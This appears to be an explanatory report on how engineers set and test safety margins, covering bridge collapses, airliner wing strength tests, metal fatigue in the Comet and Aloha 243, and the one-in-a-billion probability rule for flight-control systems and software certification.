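The bridge code's target, a reliability index of 3.5, corresponds to about 2 failures per 10,000 bridges over a 75-year life, or about one in 320,000 a year if spread evenly. Cook's rate for American bridges, one in 4,700 a year, is roughly seventy times higher.

The two figures do not measure quite the same thing. The target applies to one girder in a new bridge, while Cook counted failures of bridges of all ages, most of them older than the current code. But the main reason for the gap is that the calculation behind the target covers only traffic and the bridge's own weight, and most bridges that collapse do so for other reasons. Montalvo and Cook's percentages imply these numbers:

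| Cause | Collapses | Share of all 428 | Median age (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood, scour and other action of water | 237 | 55% | 54 |
| Collision | 82 | 19% | 43 |
| Overload | 60 | 14% | 68 |
| Deterioration | 36 | 8% | 48 |

*Scour* is the digging away of a riverbed by fast water. It can leave a pier unsupported and bring down a bridge even if its girders are as strong as the designer calculated. The floods that cause this are not especially rare over the life of a bridge. Wirkijowski and Moon studied 125 bridges in three states that failed through flooding or scour. Among the failures they could match to nearby river gauges, the 100-year flood was the level that the peak flow had most often exceeded. A flood of that size has a 1 per cent chance of occurring in any year, so a bridge that stands for 75 years has about a 53 per cent chance of meeting at least one.

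Engineers do assess this danger, but with limited success. Only 18 per cent of the 125 bridges were rated "scour critical", meaning their foundations are unstable or could become so. About 10 per cent of all bridges over water in those states had the same rating, so it has some predictive value. But a quarter of the failed bridges were in the safest class, and another quarter had never been evaluated. Either the floods were worse than the assessors had assumed, or the assessors had misjudged the foundations.

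Overload is the cause that the code's calculation does cover, but bridges still fail from it more often than the target allows. If 14 per cent of Cook's failures were overloads, the rate would be about one in 33,000 a year, ten times the design figure. These bridges had a median age of 68 years, and inspectors had found the beams or trusses deficient in more than half of them, so the calibrators' assumption about maintenance often did not hold.

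The table has no row for mistakes in design or construction, though some may have caused collapses listed as overloads. Lee and colleagues count these mistakes separately. They had hoped a good record of failures would let code writers set the target probability from experience, but concluded that the records contain too little information about the hazards and the designs.

### Four collapses and the rules that followed

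The bridge at Ashtabula, Ohio, had been in use for eleven years when it fell in December 1876. According to Structure magazine, Amasa Stone, the railroad's president, took a type of truss he had often built in wood and made it entirely of iron. Joseph Tomlinson, the engineer who drew the plans, told him the braces were too weak, and Stone fired him.

The Ashtabula bridge was weak in the parts under compression. A long thin bar squeezed end to end bows sideways, as a plastic ruler does when pressed on its end, and gives way at a load far below the one that would crush it. Each brace at Ashtabula was a bundle of slender iron beams set side by side, with little to stop them from buckling one at a time. Three engineers working for the state legislature calculated that riveting plates across the bundles would have made the braces five times as strong and the top of the truss ten times as strong.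 McCullough prefers another explanation, that derailed wheels tore up the floor of the bridge. Both may be true, but the three engineers thought the compression members were so weak that the bridge would eventually have failed anyway.

Ohio's legislators considered a bill to set design loads and stresses and appoint a qualified inspector, but it never passed. The rules changed mainly through the railroads, which in the following decade increasingly bought bridges built to printed specifications, such as one the engineer Theodore Cooper published in 1884. These specifications set the design loads and lowered the stress allowed in long, thin compression members.

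The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State fell in November 1940, four months after it opened. According to Invention & Technology, its deck had some of the shallowest and narrowest stiffening of any long suspension bridge yet built, and the wind was blowing at only 42 miles per hour. The designers had treated wind as a steady sideways push, and the bridge was strong enough to withstand a much harder push of that kind. They did not account for how a flexible deck can draw energy from the wind. As the deck twisted, its angle to the wind changed, and the force on it changed in time with the motion, making each twist bigger than the last. The replacement, which opened in 1950, had a much deeper, open truss, and engineers tested models of it in a wind tunnel first. Such tests then became normal practice for long suspension bridges.

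The I-35W bridge in Minneapolis fell during the evening rush hour on 1 August 2007, killing thirteen people. The fault was in its gusset plates, the steel sheets that join the bars of a truss. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that some were half an inch thick and should have been about twice that. The bridge still carried traffic for forty years, during which its owners added a thicker deck and heavier barriers. On the day it fell, contractors had piled sand, gravel and machinery above the weakest plates.

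Engineers had recalculated the bridge's capacity during those forty years, but in such checks they normally covered only the bars and assumed that the joints were stronger. A calculation that the original designers should have done would have revealed the error using existing theory. After the collapse, the Federal Highway Administration told owners to include gusset plates when they rated truss bridges.

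On 26 March 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost power in Baltimore and hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six road workers. The NTSB later traced the ship's first blackout to a wire that a badly placed label had kept from seating properly. In 1991, AASHTO had published a method for calculating the yearly chance that a ship would bring a bridge down, in response to the 1980 collapse of Florida's Sunshine Skyway Bridge, which was hit by a freighter and in which 35 people died. New bridges had to meet the standard, but the calculation was only recommended for existing ones such as the Key Bridge, which had opened in 1977.

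The bridge's owner never calculated its risk of collapse. When the NTSB did so in 2025, it found a risk almost thirty times AASHTO's limit for important bridges, which is one collapse in 10,000 years. That is nearly a 3 in 1,000 chance of collapse each year, or about one in five over 75 years. The NTSB then urged the owners of 68 other bridges to calculate the risk for theirs.

The designers of the Tacoma bridge relied on an incomplete theory. For the Minneapolis and Baltimore bridges, the method existed, but nobody applied it where it was needed. The Ashtabula collapse involved some of both problems, since engineers at the time knew the braces were too weak but also wanted better experiments on how iron buckles.

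### Success and slimmer bridges

In 1977 Paul Sibly, a doctoral student in London, proposed an explanation for why good engineers keep having failures like the Tacoma Narrows collapse. According to American Scientist, he studied failures that happened when designers applied an existing method to a new situation. A new type of bridge starts out with large safety margins because engineers don't fully trust it. When the first examples stand up, designers make the next ones longer and lighter, and each success looks like evidence that the margins were too large. Eventually an effect that was negligible in the early bridges becomes large enough to destroy one.

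Suspension bridges are a clear example of this process, as their decks became shallower relative to their spans. The deck of the Golden Gate Bridge (1937) was about 1/168 as deep as its main span was long. The ratio was about 1/209 for New York's Bronx-Whitestone Bridge (1939) and 1/350 for Tacoma Narrows. A storm had wrecked the suspension bridge at Wheeling, Virginia, in 1854, showing the danger of wind, but by the 1930s designers were paying more attention to recent successes.

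The problem is much older than iron bridges. Galileo told of ships and obelisks that broke apart although their builders had carefully scaled them up from smaller ones that worked (AISC, 2006). Doubling every dimension of a beam multiplies its weight by eight but its cross-sectional area by only four, so an exact enlargement of a safe structure may not be safe.

Sibly and his supervisor, Alastair Walker, also noticed that the collapses came about 30 years apart. Discover lists five: the Dee Bridge in England in 1847, the Tay Bridge in Scotland in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940 and Melbourne's West Gate Bridge in 1970. The gaps are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. One explanation is that a new generation of engineers takes about 30 years to replace the one that remembers the last disaster.

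The Quebec Bridge doesn't fit that explanation very well. It fell during construction because large compression members, each made of several parts, had too little steel tying the parts together. Its consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, had written the specifications of 1884 and joined the debate about Ashtabula, but he still approved a design with much the same weakness.

Brady, in *The 30-year failure cycle*, asks whether the regular dates could be a coincidence. They could, because there were many collapses to choose from. If forty notable bridges had fallen at random times between 1847 and 1970, there would be about a one in four chance of a collapse within eighteen months of each of the three dates that divide the period into equal quarters. The real collapses fit those dates no more closely than that. The pattern would be much less regular if the list included the Ashtabula disaster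 or the Silver Bridge, whose fall into the Ohio River in 1967 killed 46 people.

Henry Petroski, an engineer at Duke University who wrote widely about failure, used the pattern to forecast that a major cable-stayed bridge would collapse in about 2000, as the Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters* reports. In this type, straight cables run from the towers to the deck, and designers had been extending it rapidly. The year passed without such a collapse. A new footbridge in London swayed so badly in June 2000 that its owners closed it, but it did not fall and was not cable-stayed. A large cable-stayed bridge collapsed in Genoa in 2018, but it dated from the 1960s and its cables had corroded.

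After the Minneapolis collapse, Petroski told Discover that 2007 "might still be in the range". If a disaster still counts when it comes seven years late, the cycle is hard to refute. Minneapolis was also a poor match because the I-35W bridge was a conventional 1960s truss with a mistake in its joints. The idea that success tempts designers to cut margins doesn't depend on a regular cycle, and it describes Tacoma well. It doesn't explain Baltimore, where the bridge had stayed the same for 47 years while the ships passing under it grew larger.

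## An airliner's wing and fuselage: strength tests and fatigue

An airliner enters service with better evidence of its strength than a bridge does, because its manufacturer can test a specimen until it breaks. However, engineers have misread that evidence more than once.

### Limit load and ultimate load

Designers of an airliner's structure start from *limit load*, the greatest load they expect in service, for example in a sharp pull-up or a violent gust. *Ultimate load* is normally 1.5 times limit load, a multiplier set by section 25.303 of the American aviation rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Factor of safety*. Section 25.305, *Strength and deformation* (2010), requires the structure to withstand limit load without being left harmfully bent, and to hold ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing.

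*QF 32 and the Airbus A380*, a post on an engineers' mailing list, gives an airliner's limit load as 2.5 g upwards and 1 g downwards for manoeuvres with the flaps retracted. The wings of a 200-tonne aircraft must therefore carry 500 tonnes without permanent damage, and 750 tonnes for three seconds. The second load is 1.5 times the first, a margin similar to that of the bridge girder described earlier, whose factored load was 1.63 times its unfactored load.

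The 1.5 factor came from experience rather than theory. American designers in the 1920s used a nominal factor of 2. They also spread the load over the wing without considering aerodynamics, as Modlin and Zipay note in *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft* (2014). The US Army Air Corps adopted 1.5 in 1930, at first only for tails, and made it a formal design requirement in March 1934. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen explain in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft* that aircraft already flying safely had an implied factor of about 1.5. Sixty years later, bridge engineers used the same reasoning, with better statistics, when they based their target reliability on existing bridges.

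Zipay and colleagues, engineers at NASA, think many engineers misunderstand the factor. It allows for loads above the limit, for the extra bending those loads cause, and for parts that are slightly thinner than the calculation assumed but still within tolerance. It is not meant to make up for a wrong calculation, a poor design or a misdrilled hole. If the spare strength saves an aircraft with a misdrilled hole, they regard that as luck. Muller and Schmid (1978), in a history of the factor for the US Air Force, were less strict and thought it still covered many contingencies.

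Aircraft sometimes exceed limit load, although Airbus' *A350 XWB passes ultimate load wing test* (2014) describes it as the most an aircraft would "ever encounter in its entire in-service life". In March 1966 a Boeing 707 broke up over Gotemba in Japan, in turbulence that investigators thought had pushed the load far above the design limit. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, and its passengers felt up to 5 g, twice the limit for manoeuvres and well above the ultimate figure of 3.75 g. The aircraft landed safely. It had burned much of its fuel crossing the Pacific, so each g put less force on the wings than designers assume.

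### Breaking a wing

For a full-scale strength test, the manufacturer builds an airframe that will never fly. Engineers hold it in a steel frame, attach strain gauges, and use hydraulic jacks to pull the wings upwards in steps, comparing the measured strains with their predictions as they go. A wing can be strong enough and still bend so far that its control surfaces jam. When Airbus tested the A380, engineers therefore worked the spoilers and ailerons while holding the wings near limit load for about 45 minutes, Flight International reported.

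On 14 February 2006 Airbus's engineers in Toulouse continued loading the A380's wings towards ultimate load. Both wings cracked at the same moment, between the engines, when the wingtips were more than 24 feet above their normal position (AIN, *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure*, 2006). According to FlightGlobal's *Airbus to reinforce part of A380 wing after March static test rupture*, they broke at 1.45 times limit load, about 3 per cent short of the requirement. In Boeing's 1995 test of the 777, the wing broke at about 1.54 times limit load.

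The shortfall was not a complete surprise, because Airbus's calculations had already shown "no margin at ultimate load", a phrase HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests* (2006) quotes from Flight International. AIN suggests that earlier efforts to save weight had used up the spare strength. A wing that breaks far above 1.5 times the limit load carries metal it doesn't need on every flight, so designers aim for just above 1.5.

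Airbus then reinforced the stringers, the long stiffeners that run along the wing skin, with bolted strips. The strips and bolts added 30 kilograms to each aircraft already built, according to *A380 modification because of the test results*, a forum thread that reproduces a Flight International report. Noël Forgeard, joint head of Airbus's majority owner, told reporters that "the static test of the wing will not be redone", according to Flight International. Airbus instead presented its analysis of the failure to the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Kingsley-Jones quotes the company's head of A380 wing engineering as saying that EASA had approved this approach. EASA certified the aircraft that December.

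Some onlookers thought this was cheating. A commenter on a travellers' forum, planemechanic (2006), in *Airbus A380 reaches milestone of 1000 flight hours*, wanted Airbus to break a redesigned wing and see whether it passed. The complaint had some merit, because the calculation had overestimated the wing's strength and Airbus was relying on the same kind of calculation to show that the strips were enough. But the error was only 3 per cent, the engineers now knew exactly where the wing gave way, and the change was small. EASA could accept the A380 calculation because the broken wing had just shown how accurate the method was. Another American rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Proof of structure*, similarly allows analysis alone only for kinds of structure where experience has shown the method to be reliable, and requires tests for the rest.

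Even a second test would have settled less than the commenter hoped, because it would have added only one specimen. Suppose that wings of the same design break at 1.54 times limit load on average, with a standard deviation of 3 per cent. About one in five would then break below 1.5 times limit load, though practically none would break near limit load itself. The FAA has dealt with part of this problem since 1970. FAA's *AC 25.307-1* (2014) records that a manufacturer testing a part with no alternative load path must correct the result for the strength of the material, in case the specimen came from an unusually good batch.

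### Why metal tires

A strength test on a new airframe also cannot show what twenty years of flying will do to it. Metal may break under a load it has already carried thousands of times, because each repetition can start a tiny crack or lengthen an existing one. Engineers call this *fatigue*. Most steels don't fatigue below a certain stress, but the aluminium alloys in aircraft have no clear safe threshold, as the sociologist John Downer explains in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010). Inspectors cannot find cracks shorter than about 0.04 inches.

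A fuselage goes through one large stress cycle on every flight, as the crew pressurises and then depressurises the cabin. The pressure stretches the skin around its circumference with a stress of *pr/t*, where *p* is the pressure difference, *r* the radius and *t* the skin thickness. For a hypothetical cabin with a radius of 60 inches, a skin 0.04 inches thick and a pressure difference of 8.25 pounds per square inch, the stress is about 12,400 pounds per square inch, roughly a quarter of what would permanently stretch a typical aircraft aluminium. A round hole in the skin raises the stress at its edge to about 2.5 times that, or 31,000 pounds per square inch. Tighter corners raise it further, so fatigue cracks usually begin at windows, hatches and rivet holes.

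### The Comet

De Havilland's Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in May 1952. It cruised above 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners of the time, and the pressure difference across its cabin wall was about 50% greater than usual. Engineers called this working pressure P. British rules required a cabin to withstand 1⅓ P without permanent deformation and 2P without breaking.

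De Havilland went further, designing the cabin for 2½ P and testing a section of it to 2P. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) found that the company, the regulator and other experts all believed that a cabin that survived 2P undamaged would not fail from fatigue at P. De Havilland took the test section to between P and 2P about thirty times, then to slightly over P another 2,000 times. In 1953, when regulators began to ask for more fatigue testing, it put the same section through a further 16,000 cycles before a crack at the corner of a window ended the test. The company expected a Comet to make 10,000 flights, so this looked like an ample margin.

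On 10 January 1954 a Comet that had made 1,290 pressurised flights broke up after leaving Rome and fell into the sea near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline stopped flying its Comets while de Havilland modified every part it suspected, including parts of the wing that might have fatigued, but nobody suspected fatigue in the cabin. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later a second Comet, which had made only 900 pressurised flights, broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

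Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment then took a Comet out of service, submerged its fuselage in a tank and repeatedly pumped more water into the cabin. Water hardly compresses, so the cabin would split without exploding and they could see where the break began. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* gives 1,230 flights before the test and 1,830 simulated flights in the tank. Wanhill, Molent and Barter (2016), in *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity*, give 1,231 and 1,825. Both counts total about 3,060 cycles. Wanhill, Molent and Barter add that the cabin failed during a cycle at a third above working pressure. The fracture started at the corner of an escape hatch. Searchers later recovered a piece of the Elba aircraft's roof containing two antenna windows, and found fatigue there too.

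The corners of the cabin windows had a radius of about three inches, so the windows were less square than popular accounts suggest. De Havilland had calculated the average stress near these corners, which was less than half the strength of the metal, and relied on its tests for what the calculation did not cover. But why did its test section last at least five times as long as the aircraft in the tank?

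The FAA blames the earlier overload. To illustrate with invented round numbers, suppose the metal at a window corner yields at 50,000 pounds per square inch, and working pressure puts 40,000 on it. On an ordinary Comet, the stress at the corner rises from zero to 40,000 and falls back on every flight. At 2P, twice the working pressure, the stress would reach 80,000 if the metal didn't yield, but it yields at 50,000 and stretches a little. When the pressure comes off, the surrounding skin springs back and the stress at the corner falls by the full 80,000, which leaves the stretched metal at 30,000 in compression. From then on, each cycle at working pressure takes the corner from −30,000 to only +10,000. Cracks grow mainly while tension pulls them open, so the corner lasts far longer.

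Vose, the nineteenth-century bridge engineer, feared that a load test might cripple a bridge without anyone noticing. De Havilland's strength test instead strengthened the cabin that was later used for the fatigue test. This was worse, because no aircraft in service had received the same treatment, so the fatigue test overstated how long they would last. If the company had tested only as hard as the law required, it might have got a more accurate answer. From July 1956, British rules required the fatigue test to use a complete cabin that had not been through strength tests.

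### Assuming the cracks are there

The Comet's designers followed the *safe-life* principle. They calculated how many flights the structure could make before cracks became likely, and planned to repair or replace it by then. The two accidents showed that this number could be badly wrong. In the late 1950s manufacturers moved to *fail-safe* design, which gives loads more than one path through the structure, so that if one part breaks, the parts around it carry the load until someone finds the break. Boeing's 707 had alternative load paths and features to stop or divert a spreading crack.

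This still assumed that a new aircraft began without serious flaws. In December 1969 an American F-111 bomber lost a wing after only 107 flight hours, at less than half its design limit. The steel had contained a flaw more than 23 millimetres long since manufacture, and inspectors had missed it. The US Air Force responded with *damage tolerance*, under which designers must assume that cracks exist from the first day, calculate how fast they will grow, and schedule inspections to catch them before they become critical. According to Wanhill and colleagues, the Air Force's 1974 rules for a part that relies on slow crack growth required designers to assume a 1.27-millimetre crack at the corner of a hole and show that it could not grow large enough to cause failure within two inspection periods.

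Suppose a crack's growth per flight is proportional to the square of its length, which is roughly right for many aluminium parts, and that it takes 20,000 flights to grow from one millimetre to two. Starting at 1.27 millimetres, it would reach a critical length of 50 millimetres after about 30,700 flights. If inspectors can reliably find cracks only from 5 millimetres upwards, they have only the last 7,200 flights to find it. Inspecting every 3,600 flights gives them two chances. If actual loads make the crack grow twice as fast as calculated, they may get only one chance.

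Airlines now follow inspection schedules of this kind. In a directive on the A380, EASA required operators to inspect part of a wing spar for cracks within 3,074 flights and then every 1,250 flights. An operator that found a crack had to get repair instructions from Airbus before the aircraft flew again.

The method depends on looking in the right place. In 1977 a 707 freighter lost half its tailplane just before landing at Lusaka in Zambia. The designers had expected any cracks to appear in the fittings that attached the tailplane, so inspectors concentrated on those, but the crack started at a fastener hole in the spar. The tailplane had a second load path, but it failed before anyone noticed that the first had gone. Boeing had stiffened this version of the tailplane without repeating the full-scale fatigue test, as the rules then allowed. Engineers ran the test after the crash and reproduced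 the failure. The US Air Force had learned much the same from a fighter crash in 1973. Lincoln recounts that it then stopped counting a structure as fail-safe unless inspectors had a programme for finding the broken part in time.

### Aloha 243

On 28 April 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was climbing through 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands when about 18 feet of its cabin roof tore away. A flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, was swept out and died. The pilots landed the aircraft with the front rows of passengers in the open air.

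Boeing had designed the fuselage to prevent this. Metal straps divided the skin into panels ten inches square, so that a crack would turn at a strap and open a flap of skin, releasing the pressure gently. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. Boeing had tested it by driving 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, and had put half a fuselage through 150,000 pressure cycles, twice the intended life, without a major crack. The Aloha aircraft had made 89,680 flights, many of them too short to need full pressure.

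The tests did not include poor glue or sea air. On early 737s, Boeing had glued the overlapping sheets of skin as well as riveting them, and the glue sometimes failed to stick. Salt water got into the gaps, corrosion forced the sheets apart, and the rivets had to carry loads that the glue should have shared. Tiny cracks formed at neighboring rivets in the same row. Because the straps had also come unglued, they could not stop the long crack that formed when the tiny ones joined, which happened faster than anyone expected.

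Downer calls this an *epistemic accident*, one caused by a belief that engineers reasonably held at the time but that turned out to be false. He argues that no test can include everything that happens to an aircraft over decades, so engineers have to choose what to leave out. They choose using the same theory that the test is supposed to check, so an aircraft may pass even where the theory is wrong. Boeing's engineers thought pressure cycles were what mattered, so they applied them to a new, properly glued fuselage in a dry building. Downer concludes that some accidents are unavoidable even if everyone does their job well. He expects these accidents to be more common in innovative designs and to recur until someone finds the mistaken belief, as happened with the Comets.

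Others think people missed the warnings. Wanhill and colleagues say proper maintenance could have found the damage. They point out that Boeing stopped using this gluing process in 1972 and issued bulletins about the seams in 1972, 1974 and 1987. The FAA ordered inspections in 1987, and less than a year before the accident an engineer named Swift publicly discussed the danger of many small cracks joining. The TU Delft lecture *Design philosophies* (2018) also says that Aloha had not done inspections that Boeing advised.

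Downer knows that investigators blamed the maintenance. He notes that Aloha said it had complied with every FAA order, and argues that engineers who saw small cracks had no reason to think them urgent, because they believed such cracks could not grow to 40 inches between inspections. That belief may explain why nobody treated the cracks as an emergency, but it doesn't excuse skipping inspections of a seam with a known defect. The accident seems to have resulted from both a false belief and ordinary neglect. Downer says he uses it as an illustration and that his argument would hold without it.

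The Comet fits his category better, because the regulator and the leading experts shared de Havilland's mistake, but "unavoidable" is still too strong. A fatigue test on a fresh cabin would have exposed its short life before the aircraft carried passengers. Engineers in 1952 knew how to run one, but thought they already had the answer. Downer could reply that there is always another test nobody has thought of. That is true, but it doesn't establish how many accidents are of this kind. He says only that they are a small part of a larger number of accidents, most of which could be prevented by better work.

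### Carbon fibre

Since 2011 the FAA has required makers of large airliners to use full-scale fatigue tests to find when cracks would start to appear in many places at once, and to limit the aircraft's life accordingly. Wanhill and colleagues see this as, in effect, a return to the safe-life approach, in addition to the inspections.

The newest airliners have wings and fuselages made largely of composites, mostly carbon fibres in plastic. Under the same American rules, they must meet the 1.5 factor, and the manufacturer must show that fatigue, manufacturing defects or accidental damage will not cause a catastrophic failure during the aircraft's working life. The A350's mostly carbon-fibre wing held ultimate load in December 2013 with its tips bent more than five metres.

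Composites resist fatigue well, but a dropped tool or a knock from a baggage truck can separate their layers without leaving much of a mark. FAA guidance therefore bases the strength a damaged part must keep on how easy the damage is to notice. A part with damage too slight for an inspector to see must still carry ultimate load for the rest of its life. If a scheduled inspection would reveal the damage, the part must carry at least limit load until that inspection. Manufacturers generally meet these requirements with a "no growth" rule, keeping stresses low enough that damage of the assumed size does not spread. They check this by repeatedly loading deliberately damaged specimens.

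In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) credits the reliability of airliners to service experience with designs that change slowly. Downer therefore saw the move away from aluminium as a risk. Engineers had learned how aluminium fails over decades, through failures that killed many people. The first airliner with a mostly composite fuselage, Boeing's 787, began carrying passengers in 2011, so the oldest have been in service for about fifteen years. By comparison, Aloha's 737 was nearly nineteen years old when its roof came off.

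## An airliner's control systems: the one-in-a-billion requirement

A manufacturer can break a wing in a hangar and measure the load that broke it. It must also show that the aircraft's flight controls, hydraulics, electrical supply and computers will not fail in a way that causes a crash. For these systems, the American rules set a limit on the probability of failure that is too low for any test to confirm.

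### Where the figure came from

Under section 25.1309 of the American rules, engineers list each system's *failure conditions*, the states in which failures could leave the aircraft, such as having no hydraulic pressure. They class each condition by the harm it could do, and the more harmful it is, the rarer it must be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the rule, gives these figures:

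| Class | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or much more work for the crew, perhaps with injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few people badly hurt or killed | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

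A single failure must also never cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely the failure is. The rule itself contains no numbers for the three classes. It requires a catastrophic condition to be "extremely improbable", meaning that it is not expected to happen during the whole working life of all aircraft of that type.

British regulators worked out the one-in-a-billion figure in the 1960s for Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flying hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore set Concorde's limit for severe accidents caused by system faults at one per ten million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every possible failure was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share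 of the limit, or one in a billion per flying hour.

The figure therefore comes from an accident rate, a rough percentage and a convenient round number. The FAA adopted it in 1982 and has kept it because aircraft designed under it have been acceptably safe, which is much the same reason engineers kept the bridge target and the wing factor. The FAA adds that a calculated probability of one in a billion does not satisfy the rule if experience shows that the failure can happen.

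### A thousand years of testing

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−λn), which falls to 5 per cent when λ is about 3/*n*. So after *n* hours without a failure, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. To show a rate of one failure per billion hours, they need three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to fly that many hours.

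In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a slightly different requirement, one chance in a billion of failure during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies of such a system on test, the expected wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

They also asked whether finding and fixing bugs would be quicker. In an earlier experiment, researchers removed bugs from a program one at a time, and its chance of failing on any given input dropped from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent after six were removed. Butler and Finelli assumed that the program would keep improving at the same pace and calculated that it would meet the requirement after 23 bugs were removed. But each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.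 Even the fastest-improving of the six programs in the experiment would have needed 45,000 years.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined the other kinds of evidence that engineers can collect before a system enters service. Each kind had limits, and even combined they often fell several orders of magnitude short of the requirement. Their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible. Engineers then have to ask whether the simulation is accurate and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

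Airliners have a far better safety record than tests of their control systems could demonstrate. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, supposes that testing can show only that a system fails dangerously no more than once in 10,000 hours. If each aircraft had a hundred critical systems that failed that often, and every failure caused a crash, the world's jets would have about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. They had about 40 accidents a year, including those caused by pilots' mistakes.

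### Multiplying small probabilities

Engineers fill most of this gap with *redundancy*, fitting spare parts that can take over if one fails. Suppose an aircraft has three flight computers, any one of which can do the job, and each fails once in 1,000 hours. Testing one computer for 3,000 hours without a failure, about four months of running day and night, is enough to support that rate. If the three fail independently, the probability that all of them fail in the same hour is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion. Testing the combined system directly to support that figure would take over 340,000 years.

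Downer (2009) points out in *When Failure is an Option* that this arithmetic made redundancy a way of demonstrating reliability as well as achieving it. But the multiplication is valid only if the failures are unrelated. Suppose one computer failure in a hundred has a cause that disables all three, such as a shared power supply or the same bug. The aircraft then loses all its computers once in 100,000 hours, 10,000 times as often as the limit allows. To stay within the limit, no more than one computer failure in a million could have a shared cause, and nobody could establish that in a four-month test.

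*Common-cause failure*, in which a single event disables several redundant parts, has surprised the industry more than once. In June 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying into volcanic ash. Airlines had thought this so unlikely that they taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. The engines restarted at a lower altitude, and the crew landed safely. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems. The pilots had to steer by varying the thrust of the other two engines, and 112 people died in the crash landing.

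Identical copies of a program are especially likely to fail together because they contain the same bugs. In June 1996 a guidance computer on Europe's first Ariane 5 rocket produced a number too large for its software to handle and shut down. Its backup, which ran the same program, had already shut down for the same reason, and the rocket broke up 39 seconds into its flight.

Using separately written programs has limited benefit because programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. Bishop cites studies suggesting that this makes dangerous failures at most a hundred times rarer. Butler and Finelli observe that nobody can confirm by experiment that the programs fail independently at such low rates, for the same reason that nobody can test the whole system.

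The FAA treats any set of failures as one failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. It gives engineers a list of shared causes to look for, from leaking fluids to maintenance errors. Engineers can keep duplicate parts well apart and give them separate power supplies, but they must still judge whether they have found every connection, and the one-in-a-billion figure depends on that judgement.

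A backup may also fail unnoticed while it is idle. In 1995 the FAA criticised the rudder control of the Boeing 737, whose valve had a reserve part that did so little work that it could have stayed broken for a long time. Until someone found the fault, one more failure would have been enough to cause a disaster.

### How software gets approved

Programs do not wear out, so software failures come from mistakes present from the start. Engineers usually have no believable failure rate for software to include in the multiplication. Regulators instead accept evidence that developers followed a strict process, normally the one in DO-178C, a standard that the American aviation body RTCA published in 2011.

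Under DO-178C, developers grade each program from A to E according to the worst consequence of its failure. For level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, they must meet 71 objectives covering plans, requirements, code, tests and records. People who did not write the program must check much of the work. Developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. They also trace the code back to the requirements to make sure the program does only what the requirements specify.

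They must show how thoroughly the tests exercised the program, too. Suppose a program should raise the landing gear only if the aircraft is airborne and either the pilot has moved the lever or an override is on. These three conditions have eight combinations. At level A the testers need not try all eight, but they must show that each condition can change the result by itself. Four tests are enough:

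- airborne, with only the lever moved: the gear goes up;
- on the ground, with only the lever moved: it stays down;
- airborne, with neither: it stays down;
- airborne, with only the override on: it goes up.

With twenty conditions, the method needs as few as 21 tests, whereas testing every combination would take more than a million. It is a good way to find code that nobody has properly tested, but it cannot reveal that a requirement was wrong.

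None of this produces a failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard as offering no guidance on predicting one from how a program was developed, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini were scathing about the previous version, DO-178B. They paraphrased its position as being that nobody could prove the required reliability, so "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". They concede that some people called this paraphrase a caricature.

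Littlewood and Strigini's more useful criticism is that showing that developers followed good practice is different from showing that a program has a low failure rate. Careful development gives reason to think that a program may contain no dangerous faults, but it does not show how often the program will fail if it does contain one. They also complain that after twenty years of experience, the industry had collected little evidence of how well these practices work.

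### Downer's explanation

If the tests are far too short and the calculations assume independence that nobody can prove, airliners should be much less reliable than manufacturers claim. They are reliable anyway, which Downer calls the aviation paradox. Engine tests involve the same kind of guesswork as fatigue tests. To certify an engine, engineers fire dead birds into it, using freshly killed ones because thawed birds have lost moisture. They still argue over which species to use, how many birds to fire and at what speed.

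Downer argues that regulators judge a new airliner's reliability from the performance of earlier ones, not from tests and models, even if the paperwork suggests otherwise. They satisfy themselves that the changes will do no harm, then assume that the new airliner will be about as reliable as its predecessors. He calls the process "actuarial more than it is predictive" and compares it to an army judging a rifle by how often the same model has failed before.

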